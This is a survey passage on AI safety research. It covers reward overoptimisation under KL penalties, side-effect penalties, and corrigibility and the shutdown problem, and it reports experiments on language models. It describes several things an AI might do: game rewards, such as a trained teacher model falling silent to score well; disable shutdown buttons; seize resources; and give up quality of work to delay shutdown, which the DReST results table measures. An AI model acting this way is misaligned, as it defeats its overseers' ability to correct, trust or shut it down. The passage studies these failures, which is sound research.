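In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. They find that whether the penalty protects against these errors depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

Suppose an answer's error has a heavy tail, with a 1/*t*² chance of exceeding *t*. In the base model, errors above a million have a chance of 10⁻¹². A new policy gives such an answer once in every 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average reward rises by at least 10, since 10⁻⁵ × 1,000,000 = 10, but its divergence from the base model is only about 0.00015 nats. If the policy instead gives answers with errors above a billion once in every 100 million attempts, it gains as much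 reward with even less divergence. People get essentially the same answers as before, so the extra reward reflects no improvement.

The trick fails if the probability of an error falls fast enough as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is e^(−*t*). Choosing answers with errors above 100 in a tenth of attempts would again raise the average reward by about 10, but it would require a divergence of 9.7 nats, and looking for larger errors would not lower that number much. For light-tailed errors that are independent of the true utility, Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty can raise the true utility without limit, provided the utility has no upper bound.

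Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models from that period and found them consistent with light tails. Even the highest-scoring text found by a computer search would not have been worth using. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have added about 0.02 to its average reward and more than 13 nats to its KL divergence from the original model. This is reassuring about those two models, but errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked. They also don't claim that training would usually find the useless policies whose existence they proved.

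A bounded reward rules this failure out, which is a good reason to use caps even though a capped machine keeps checking its count. But bounds can also introduce an error. If a trading program's reward has a minimum, the program has no incentive to keep a large loss from growing once the reward has reached that minimum.

### What an imitator can't rule out

The penalty keeps the machine close to the base model, which only imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that the difference between the imitation and real people can undo the protection. If a person would never do something but the imitator gives it a small probability, a policy can do it and stay close to the imitator, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

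An ideal imitator has to leave such chances open. Cohen and colleagues study one that, like AIXI, considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that the trusted people always act normally. Another is that they act normally until a particular event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever maximises reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the second needs a program 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first.

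A policy can use that millionth by behaving normally until the event and then switching to maximising reward. Relative to the ordinary explanation, the switch adds about 14 nats of divergence. After that, the policy matches one of the imitator's own predictions, so the divergence stops growing. Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that after any simple event without precedent, some policy gets nearly the highest possible utility, while its total divergence is limited by the length of a short program, however long it acts. More data about people barely helps. It leaves fewer simple events without precedent, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

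Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, since present models are not ideal imitators. They trained a version of Mixtral to play a teacher, with a reward based on how positive the student's replies sounded. The original Mixtral played the student and served as the base model. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, with a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the base model.

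The teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to give empty replies that scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its divergence budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost no further divergence. A language model that compared the transcripts preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often.

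Longer conversations with the same budget didn't weaken the effect, although the divergence per token was lower, so developers should monitor the total divergence. The experiment supports the claim that a trained model can push its base model into simple, unhuman behaviour with little divergence. It doesn't show catastrophic behaviour, and silence was simple for a different reason from the one in the proof, where behaviour is simple because it maximises reward.

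Changing the measure of distance does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues proved that under total variation distance, a common alternative that compares probabilities by subtraction, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the flawed utility function. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

They recommend a more cautious imitator that keeps every explanation of the person's behavior that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three explanations give a 30%, a 20% and a zero chance that the person would open a certain valve, the imitator assigns it zero, and no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator will open it. The probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the machine asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true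 explanation is among those it keeps, a policy close to this imitator is at least as close to the person.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a system as large as a language model. Staying close to human behaviour would also limit what a machine far more capable than people could contribute, which Cohen and colleagues accept. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar pessimism to best-of-N by lowering an answer's score when the answer is unlike the base model's typical output. The method works if its measure of strangeness is low for ordinary answers and high for the ones that exploit the reward model, but a hard search can exploit errors in that measure too.

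## Penalising side effects

A quantilizer is less dangerous because it stays close to what a trusted person might do, but this also limits what it can achieve. Builders could instead let the machine choose unusual plans but penalise it for everything it changes along the way. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a machine that makes a few more paperclips and otherwise leaves the world much as it was. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call this second requirement the "do nothing else" part of a task. The approach is attractive because nobody has to list the harms in advance.

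Armstrong and Levinstein write the machine's utility as

U = *u* − μ × R

where *u* is the score for the task, R measures the machine's impact, and μ is the price of each unit of impact. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on R, so that success at the task can't pay for unlimited change.

The penalty, R, measures how much the world differs from one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. Each world is described by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. If a combination has a 1% chance with the AI off and a 31% chance with it on, R is at least 0.3. The hope is that no machine could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. Unpredictable effects hardly count.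 For example, an AI might swing a close election by giving one capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, but if it couldn't foresee this, the probabilities would barely change.

### Two measures of impact

Later researchers looked for measures that a computer could calculate, at least in very small worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat impact as a loss of options:

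*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*n*) × Σ max(reach(*s*′, *x*) − reach(*s*, *x*), 0)

Here *s* is the present state of the world and *s*′ is the baseline, the state to compare it with. The sum covers all *n* possible states *x*. In the simplest version, reach(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the machine could get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it couldn't. At every step the machine receives its reward minus β × *d*, where β is the weight given to impact.

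Two vases have four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/4. An older test checks only whether the machine can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for breaking the first vase, so the machine has no reason to spare the second.

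Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, looks at what the machine could achieve if it had other goals:

R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(*s*, ∅)

R(*s*, *a*) is now the task's reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Both sums run over a set of auxiliary goals, which the machine isn't supposed to pursue. Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the total reward it could collect on goal *i* if it took action *a* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a fraction of the reward the machine could collect on these goals after doing nothing, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalised. The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilt paint interferes with many goals, so a machine that protects its ability to pursue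 random ones will often protect what its designers care about too.

The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses. Energy, money and computers help with almost any goal, as in Turner's theorem about keeping options open, so a machine that acquires them gets better at most of its auxiliary goals and is penalised. Relative reachability ignores such gains. Turner and colleagues penalised them to discourage machines from avoiding correction. If people are about to switch a machine off, hiding from them increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

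This protection is weaker against a machine that is already powerful, because the measure penalises gaining the ability to take resources much more than using it. In the earlier example, a factory has 10 units of energy and could take 50 more from the valley where people live. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to make staples, which take one unit of energy each, and each step of delay reduces a reward to nine tenths of its value. Taking the valley's energy now and making 60 staples a step later is worth 54. If the machine would lose its chance by waiting, doing nothing now leaves it with 10 staples a step later, worth 9. The change relative to doing nothing is 45/9, so the penalty is 5 × λ. But if the machine can still take the energy a step later, it can make 60 staples a step after that, worth 48.6. The change is then only 5.4/48.6, and the penalty falls to λ/9.

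### A box in a corner

Researchers often test these measures in a small grid world. In this map, # is a wall, A the machine, B a box and G the goal:

```
######
#.A###
#.B..#
##...#
###.G#
######
```

The machine earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. It can push the box but not pull it. On the quickest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays for good. This takes 5 moves and scores 45. On the longer route, it goes round to the left and pushes the box to the right, which takes 7 moves and scores 43. The machine can later push the box back, though it then ends up on the other side of the box.

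A state here consists of the machine's position and the box's position. If the machine can keep moving after it reaches the goal, it can get to 60 states from the start. After it pushes the box into the corner, only 10 remain reachable, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 50/60. Pushing the box to the right puts 13 states out of reach, for a penalty of 13/60. If attainable utility uses six auxiliary goals, one for each square where the box could end up, pushing the box down rules out five of them and pushing it right rules out one.

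If the machine is penalised once for each push, at the moment it pushes, then with relative reachability the routes score 45 − β × 50/60 and 43 − β × 13/60. These scores are equal when β is 120/37.

| Measure | Penalty for the corner | Penalty for pushing right | Weight above which the machine takes the longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it return to the start? | 1 | 1 | None |
| Relative reachability | 0.83 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
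| Attainable utility | 0.83 | 0.17 | 3 |

If standing still scores 0, β must also stay below about 198, or the machine will abandon the goal. The range between 3.24 and 198 is wide because reaching the goal earns far more points than the detour loses. Turner and colleagues gave their agents only 1 point for the goal, and reaching it ended the run, which put every auxiliary goal out of reach. With λ above 1, their agents never went to the goal.

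In ten of the 13 states that the machine loses by pushing the box right, the box is in that same corner, where nobody wants it. The measure counts all states equally, so in the valley, a state in which people are alive would count no more than one in which a chair is in a different place. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily and learning the weights from people, but that brings back part of the problem of specifying what people value.

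In the researchers' experiments, agents without a penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with either of the newer measures took the longer route. But the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designer's real standard. Builders who don't know which side effects to expect can't choose a weight that way.

### What to compare the world with

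The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the machine started, but the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a machine with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. In the valley, it would have a reason to stop people from cutting down a tree or eating their harvest.

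Builders could instead use as the baseline how the world would be if the machine had never acted. The machine then has no reason to touch the sushi, but it may undo its own good work. In another test, the machine earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the machine, so an intact vase counted as a continuing side effect. The machine collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. A medical machine with the same baseline could cure a dying patient, collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by letting the patient die.

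Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step removes this incentive, because the machine is penalised for each change only once. But this comparison can miss delayed harm. When the machine puts a vase on the belt, the vase hasn't broken yet, and by the time it falls, doing nothing at that step wouldn't save it. The remedy is to predict further ahead and compare what would happen if the machine took the action and then stopped with what would happen if it did nothing at all.

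Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. If a machine is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that letting go of the wheel may even score as the least disruptive action. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but designers would have to work out the equivalent for every task.

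Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five small test worlds. Only the version of attainable utility that used the step-by-step baseline, predicted further ahead and penalised gains as well as losses passed all five. Relative reachability failed two, but it used the never-acted baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass with the step-by-step baseline and a penalty for gains, so those choices seem to matter more than whether a designer counts states or goals.

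### Large effects that people want

A cure for a common disease would change hundreds of millions of lives, and a general measure of impact counts that change along with any harm. An AI can still do necessary damage if the result is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. But the larger the benefit people want, the lower they have to set the penalty for each unit of impact, and a low penalty also permits other large changes.

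Suppose a careful cure scores 60 on the task and has an impact of 40, while a plan that seizes every hospital and laboratory scores 100 and has an impact of 60. The machine prefers seizure to doing nothing when the penalty weight μ is below 100/60, or about 1.67. It prefers the careful cure to doing nothing only when μ is below 1.5, and at those values it prefers seizure to both. As the builders lower μ, the machine therefore goes straight from doing nothing to seizing the hospitals and laboratories. If they cap the task score at 60, seizure gains nothing over the careful cure, and the machine chooses the cure at any positive μ below 1.5. The cap works here, but to set it the builders have to know roughly how much a safe plan can achieve.

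Armstrong and Levinstein warn of the same jump. Builders might lower the penalty's weight, μ, a million times while the machine does nothing, and the next reduction might take μ past the safe range. For many tasks there may be no safe range, because even the news that an AI had done something could affect politics and the economy.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" describes ways to let an AI that is penalised for side effects still help bring about a particular large effect. Suppose people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth. One AI works out the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each considers only the case in which the other is switched off and the laser will miss, so it counts giving the right coordinate as having little impact. In fact both are on, and people use the two coordinates to hit the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can see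 that the other is on. It also requires people to know exactly which effect they want and how to divide up the work, which they don't know for curing most diseases.

### Early results from SafeLife

The largest experiments with these penalties date from 2019 and 2020 and use a game called SafeLife. It follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which don't affect the agent's reward. The researchers measure side effects by how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

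Wainwright and Eckersley tested a simple penalty for each cell that differed from its starting state. In still levels where the agent had to remove cells, a moderate penalty reduced damage to green patterns from 27% to 19% of the maximum, but task performance also fell from 76% to 70%. In levels with spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random, even a smaller penalty raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 9% to 91%. The agent was destroying new growth to restore the starting state, which is the sushi problem in a larger world.

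In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation with only one auxiliary goal. An agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward each action made attainable, before training on its real task with a gradually rising penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

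| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The agent with the simple starting-state penalty did less damage than this on two of the still tasks, but it earned less reward, and with spawners it usually earned none. Turner and colleagues suspect that their penalty also helped their agent learn, which would explain why that agent sometimes scored higher than the one without a penalty.

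The results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers tested agents on the same levels used for training. When they raised the final weight well beyond 0.5, the agent stopped moving. They were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. Measuring effects on green cells also doesn't test whether the penalty would stop a machine from gathering power, which is the main reason for penalising gains.

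### Language-model agents

Nobody appears to have published a test of relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, in its original form, on a language-model agent. As *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes, researchers have mostly addressed side effects in these agents by testing for them. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces 201 tasks that check whether an agent changes anything the user didn't authorise. The test's designers have to list what is allowed in every task, whereas impact measures are meant to make such lists unnecessary.

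Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the box-in-the-corner problem to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, without an impact penalty. They weren't told that the corner mattered, and both usually pushed the box into it. The models did no better when they could review their attempts but saw only the score, and one of the rules they wrote for themselves was "Never move away from the goal's direction." After Gallego added a bare warning whenever an action was unsafe, both typically took the longer, safe route within two rounds. They could evidently find that route, but the reward gave them no reason to look for it.

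*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on agents that do favours for one another, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. The penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The penalty targeted one kind of harm that the researchers had already identified, so this is not a test of a general impact measure. Automatic reports of downstream errors seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

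*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest to a general measure. It keeps the form of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker AI overseers. The penalty is large when the overseers rate an action very differently from a cautious alternative. In a text adventure, this cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with about the same reward. In a programming test, the researchers secretly told an agent to insert security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. Without a penalty, the system accepted a flawed solution for 55% of problems. At one setting, the penalty cut this to 5%, but the share of problems solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, not far above the 12% solved by the cautious alternative alone.

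Overman and Bayati also avoid guessing the weight. Their system raises it after each violation and lowers it slightly after each safe action, which keeps the long-run rate of violations near a chosen target. They acknowledge that this is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. People would have to survive a machine's first seizure of the valley for the system to learn what weight would prevent another.

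## Making the machine accept being switched off

These limits can all fail in ways their builders didn't foresee. People could still switch the machine off if it lets them, but a maximiser with a fixed goal has a reason to stop them.

Suppose the machine in the paperclip factory will make 100 paperclips if it runs all day, but there is a 20% chance that its owners press a shutdown button before it makes any. If it leaves the button alone, it will make 80 paperclips on average. If it can disable the button and still make 95, the planner will choose to disable it.

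### What a correctable machine would do

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It must at least tolerate their efforts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself and builds other systems.

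They study this through a small example, the shutdown problem. The task is to find a utility function that makes a machine

- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- gain nothing by preventing the press;
- gain nothing by causing it;
- build other agents only if those agents obey the button too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues want a machine that has no reason to look for ways to avoid being switched off. They reject penalising it for tampering with the button, because a machine that gains when the button isn't pressed will look for loopholes in the penalty.

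A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work either. If the factory's machine gets the equivalent of 90 paperclips for a shutdown, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98, which beats the 95 it would get by disabling the button. But if a delivery of wire raises the day's possible output to 200 paperclips, leaving the button alone is worth 178 and disabling it 195. If a shortage cuts the output to 50, the machine does best by pressing the button itself. The reward would have to change whenever the machine's possible output changed.

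### Paying the machine for what it loses

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. Soares and colleagues turned the idea into a formula with two utility functions, U_N for the normal goal and U_S for shutting down:

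U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + *f* if somebody does

*f* = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

For each action the machine considers, the adjustment *f* is the utility expected if nobody presses the button minus the utility expected from shutting down. Leaving the button alone is now worth 100 paperclips whether or not anyone presses it, and disabling it is worth 95, so the machine leaves it alone. Once somebody has pressed the button, no later action can change *f*, so the machine follows U_S and shuts down.

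Soares and colleagues proved both results, and then found that the design fails in other ways. Suppose the machine writes software for a fleet of excavators, and making them obey the button would cost one paperclip. It won't pay. U_S may punish it severely for leaving excavators running after a shutdown, but *f* cancels the punishment exactly. (*Human Control* (2023) counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have shut down as well.)

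The design also rewards a kind of self-deception. Say a coin toss will give the machine 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The adjustment gives the machine the same 10 after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. A machine that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press it.

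Builders would also have to write U_S, which is harder than it sounds. If the machine is halfway through constructing a building, stopping the cranes at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building would keep parts of the machine running for days.

Utility indifference does not protect the valley. Until somebody presses the button, the machine acts exactly like an ordinary maximiser that treats a press as impossible. It may be more dangerous than an ordinary maximiser that takes the risk of shutdown into account. Suppose an ordinary maximiser can't disable its button, and stripping the valley for 60 paperclips carries a 90% chance that people shut it down before it makes any. Stripping is worth 6 paperclips on average and leaving the valley alone is worth 10, so the threat of shutdown protects the people who live there. A machine with the adjustment ignores that threat,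 compares 60 with 10, and strips the valley.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that lets authorised people change the goal of a utility-maximising agent, and proves that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". The resulting agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which is better than being indifferent to damage to them. But being able to change the goal doesn't limit what resources an agent takes before anyone changes it.

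### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the machine a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their machine aims to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know what that utility is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

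Suppose the machine thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −15. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

Switching itself off is worth 0 to the machine. If the person knows what the action is worth and vetoes it when it is bad, waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. That is 4.5 more than acting immediately, because the veto prevents an outcome that the machine's utility function also counts as a loss.

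Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine facing a rational person never does worse by waiting for that person to decide whether to switch it off. It does strictly better if it thinks its planned action could be either good or bad. This is an instance of the general principle that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

People make mistakes, however. If the person errs at rate *e* in either direction, waiting is worth

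0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 15 = 7 − 11.5*e*

The value of waiting falls to 2.5 when *e* is about 39%, and above that rate the machine does better to act without asking. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1.25, and the machine would have no reason to respect the switch.

A more realistic assumption is that people err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how unreliable the person is. With β at 5, the person allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.95.

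The 39% depends on how uncertain the machine is. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.75 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.05*e*, so an error rate of 1.5% is enough to make it stop waiting. Builders can't make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of possible actions.

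*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine and the person each know things the other doesn't, and giving either of them more information can make the machine wait either more often or less often.

This design gives the valley some protection even before anyone intervenes. If the machine assigns some probability to people valuing the valley, it has a reason to ask before it takes anything. But it will ask only if the expected benefit outweighs the loss from waiting. In the original example, it would go ahead without asking if the delay reduced its utility by more than 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person is the machine's only source of information in their game. A machine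 that could investigate for itself with a 5% error rate would have an expected utility of 6.4, compared with 5.85 from consulting a person who errs 10% of the time. It might therefore disable the switch, investigate, and then decide alone.

### When the machine is uncertain about the wrong things

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make a machine accept being switched off. They imagined a machine that maximises people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist being turned off by people who objected to being drugged.

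*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) makes a similar objection precise. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, depending on something only the person knows. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code, so it assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. A shutdown order can help it decide between those values, but it ignores the order because both are better than shutting down. In 5% of cases this loses people 50 units, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since they can never gain more than 2, they would do better not to run the machine at all.

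Hard-coding the machine to obey a shutdown order solves the problem in the example. People can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the order, it takes that route. Compensating the machine for a shutdown works if the detour lowers its utility, but fails if the detour raises it even slightly, for example by providing reusable parts from the button.

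One reply, from Milli and colleagues, is to test the machine's model of people before trusting it. The machine obeys for a trial period and checks how well it can predict people's orders. If it predicts them badly, it keeps obeying. Carey answers that a faulty machine can pass this test. If its code treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict orders for that action perfectly and then perform the bad one every time.

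Carey's objection seems right to me. The machine's uncertainty protects people only from mistakes that the builders included among the possibilities it considers, while a shutdown button is for the mistakes they missed. Carey wants a small, separately verified module that can shut the machine down even if the rest of the code is wrong, and thinks such a module could fit into the CIRL framework. Verifying a small module is much easier than verifying a utility function. But the machine must still have no incentive to remove the module, and Soares and colleagues left open how to ensure that.

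### Neth's objections

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that a machine would defer even if its code had no errors. The theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that instead gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable for any real machine, and even a maximiser that knows it may update wrongly can have good reason to refuse information.

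Neth's other objection is that the machine may misread people. A noisy line might turn a yes into a no, and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves. In Neth's example, an assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking and following the answer is worth 40.5 if the answer is always right, but less than 40 once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. If the machine could hear the answer before deciding whether to follow it, it would never expect to do worse by listening. But with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, it would book the hotel even if the user said no.

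A machine arguably shouldn't obey every order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this selective obedience is desirable or a flaw. Neth accepts that ignoring an unreliable order can be rational. But whether the machine is right to ignore it depends on its starting beliefs about what people want, and those are presumably as hard to specify as the utility function that the design was supposed to spare builders from writing.

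It may also be that machines would defer in nearly every case. Neth answers that one exception could do lasting harm if the machine used up an irreplaceable resource. The off-switch game therefore supports building machines that are unsure what people want, but it doesn't guarantee that they will defer.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) uses decision theory to prove three theorems. They show that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so.

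*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists six conditions behind one of the theorems. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of something better, and it is indifferent to swapping one part of a lottery for an equally good part. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. Finally, it cares about interfering with the button only because of the consequences.

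If such an agent can try to prevent the press, leave the button alone or press it, it will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between what it expects with the button pressed and unpressed. It will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press.

Thorstad objects to the final condition with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes once its owner gives an order, and an AI's might too. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and an agent that cares about human wishes won't want to defy the request. Thornley's theorem leaves out such requests, so Thorstad thinks it doesn't show that dangerous machines would be hard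 to switch off.

This is a reasonable defence of a machine that already cares what people want. It doesn't help with the paperclip maximiser, which doesn't.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's solution uses preferential gaps, such as the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If an AI were exactly indifferent between running and shutting down, the offer of one extra paperclip would make it prefer whichever option came with the paperclip. If it had a preferential gap between them, it would still have no preference.

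The proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown. An agent with these preferences would rather make 10 paperclips than 8 before a shutdown at noon, and 50 rather than 40 before a shutdown at midnight. But it has no preference between 10 by noon and 50 by midnight, and if it has to choose, it does so at random.

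Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies neutrality, which means that the agent never makes its results worse just to change the odds of an earlier or later shutdown. Suppose an agent is writing a legal summary. It has a 65% chance of being shut down early, with work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down late, with work that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that keeps it running, which cuts the chance of an early shutdown to 25% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score writes it. A neutral agent doesn't, because the script makes its work worse whether the shutdown comes early or late.

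### Training agents to be neutral

To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward called DReST. The agent plays the same short game many times, and the reward for round *i* is

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best possible score for a game of the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, *n* is how many times it has already chosen that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long game in each of its first four rounds. In the fifth round, a perfect long game earns 0.9² = 0.81, while a perfect short one earns 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23. The agent can't tell the rounds apart, so it can't alternate between the lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then play as well as it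 can.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks this way. The agents collected coins on a grid and could delay shutdown by stepping on a certain square. The researchers measured neutrality as how random the agent's choice of length was, from 0 to 1, and usefulness as the share of available coins it collected, given that length. On grids they hadn't seen in training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 or 0.64 for usefulness, depending on the learning algorithm. DReST agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness with both algorithms. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

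They also trained four language models on written choices. In one, a model could stop after 50,000 steps with work that scored 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with work that scored 9 or 7. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some early results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and randomly ordered options. The updated *Towards shutdownable agents* reports neutrality of 0.65 to 0.88 after DReST training, compared with at most 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward. The models almost always picked the better work for the length they chose.

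A harder test used choices like the one about the legal summary, which were unlike anything in training. The table shows how often the models gave something up to change the odds of shutdown. In the low-gain version, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low gain, ordinary reward | Low gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
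| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

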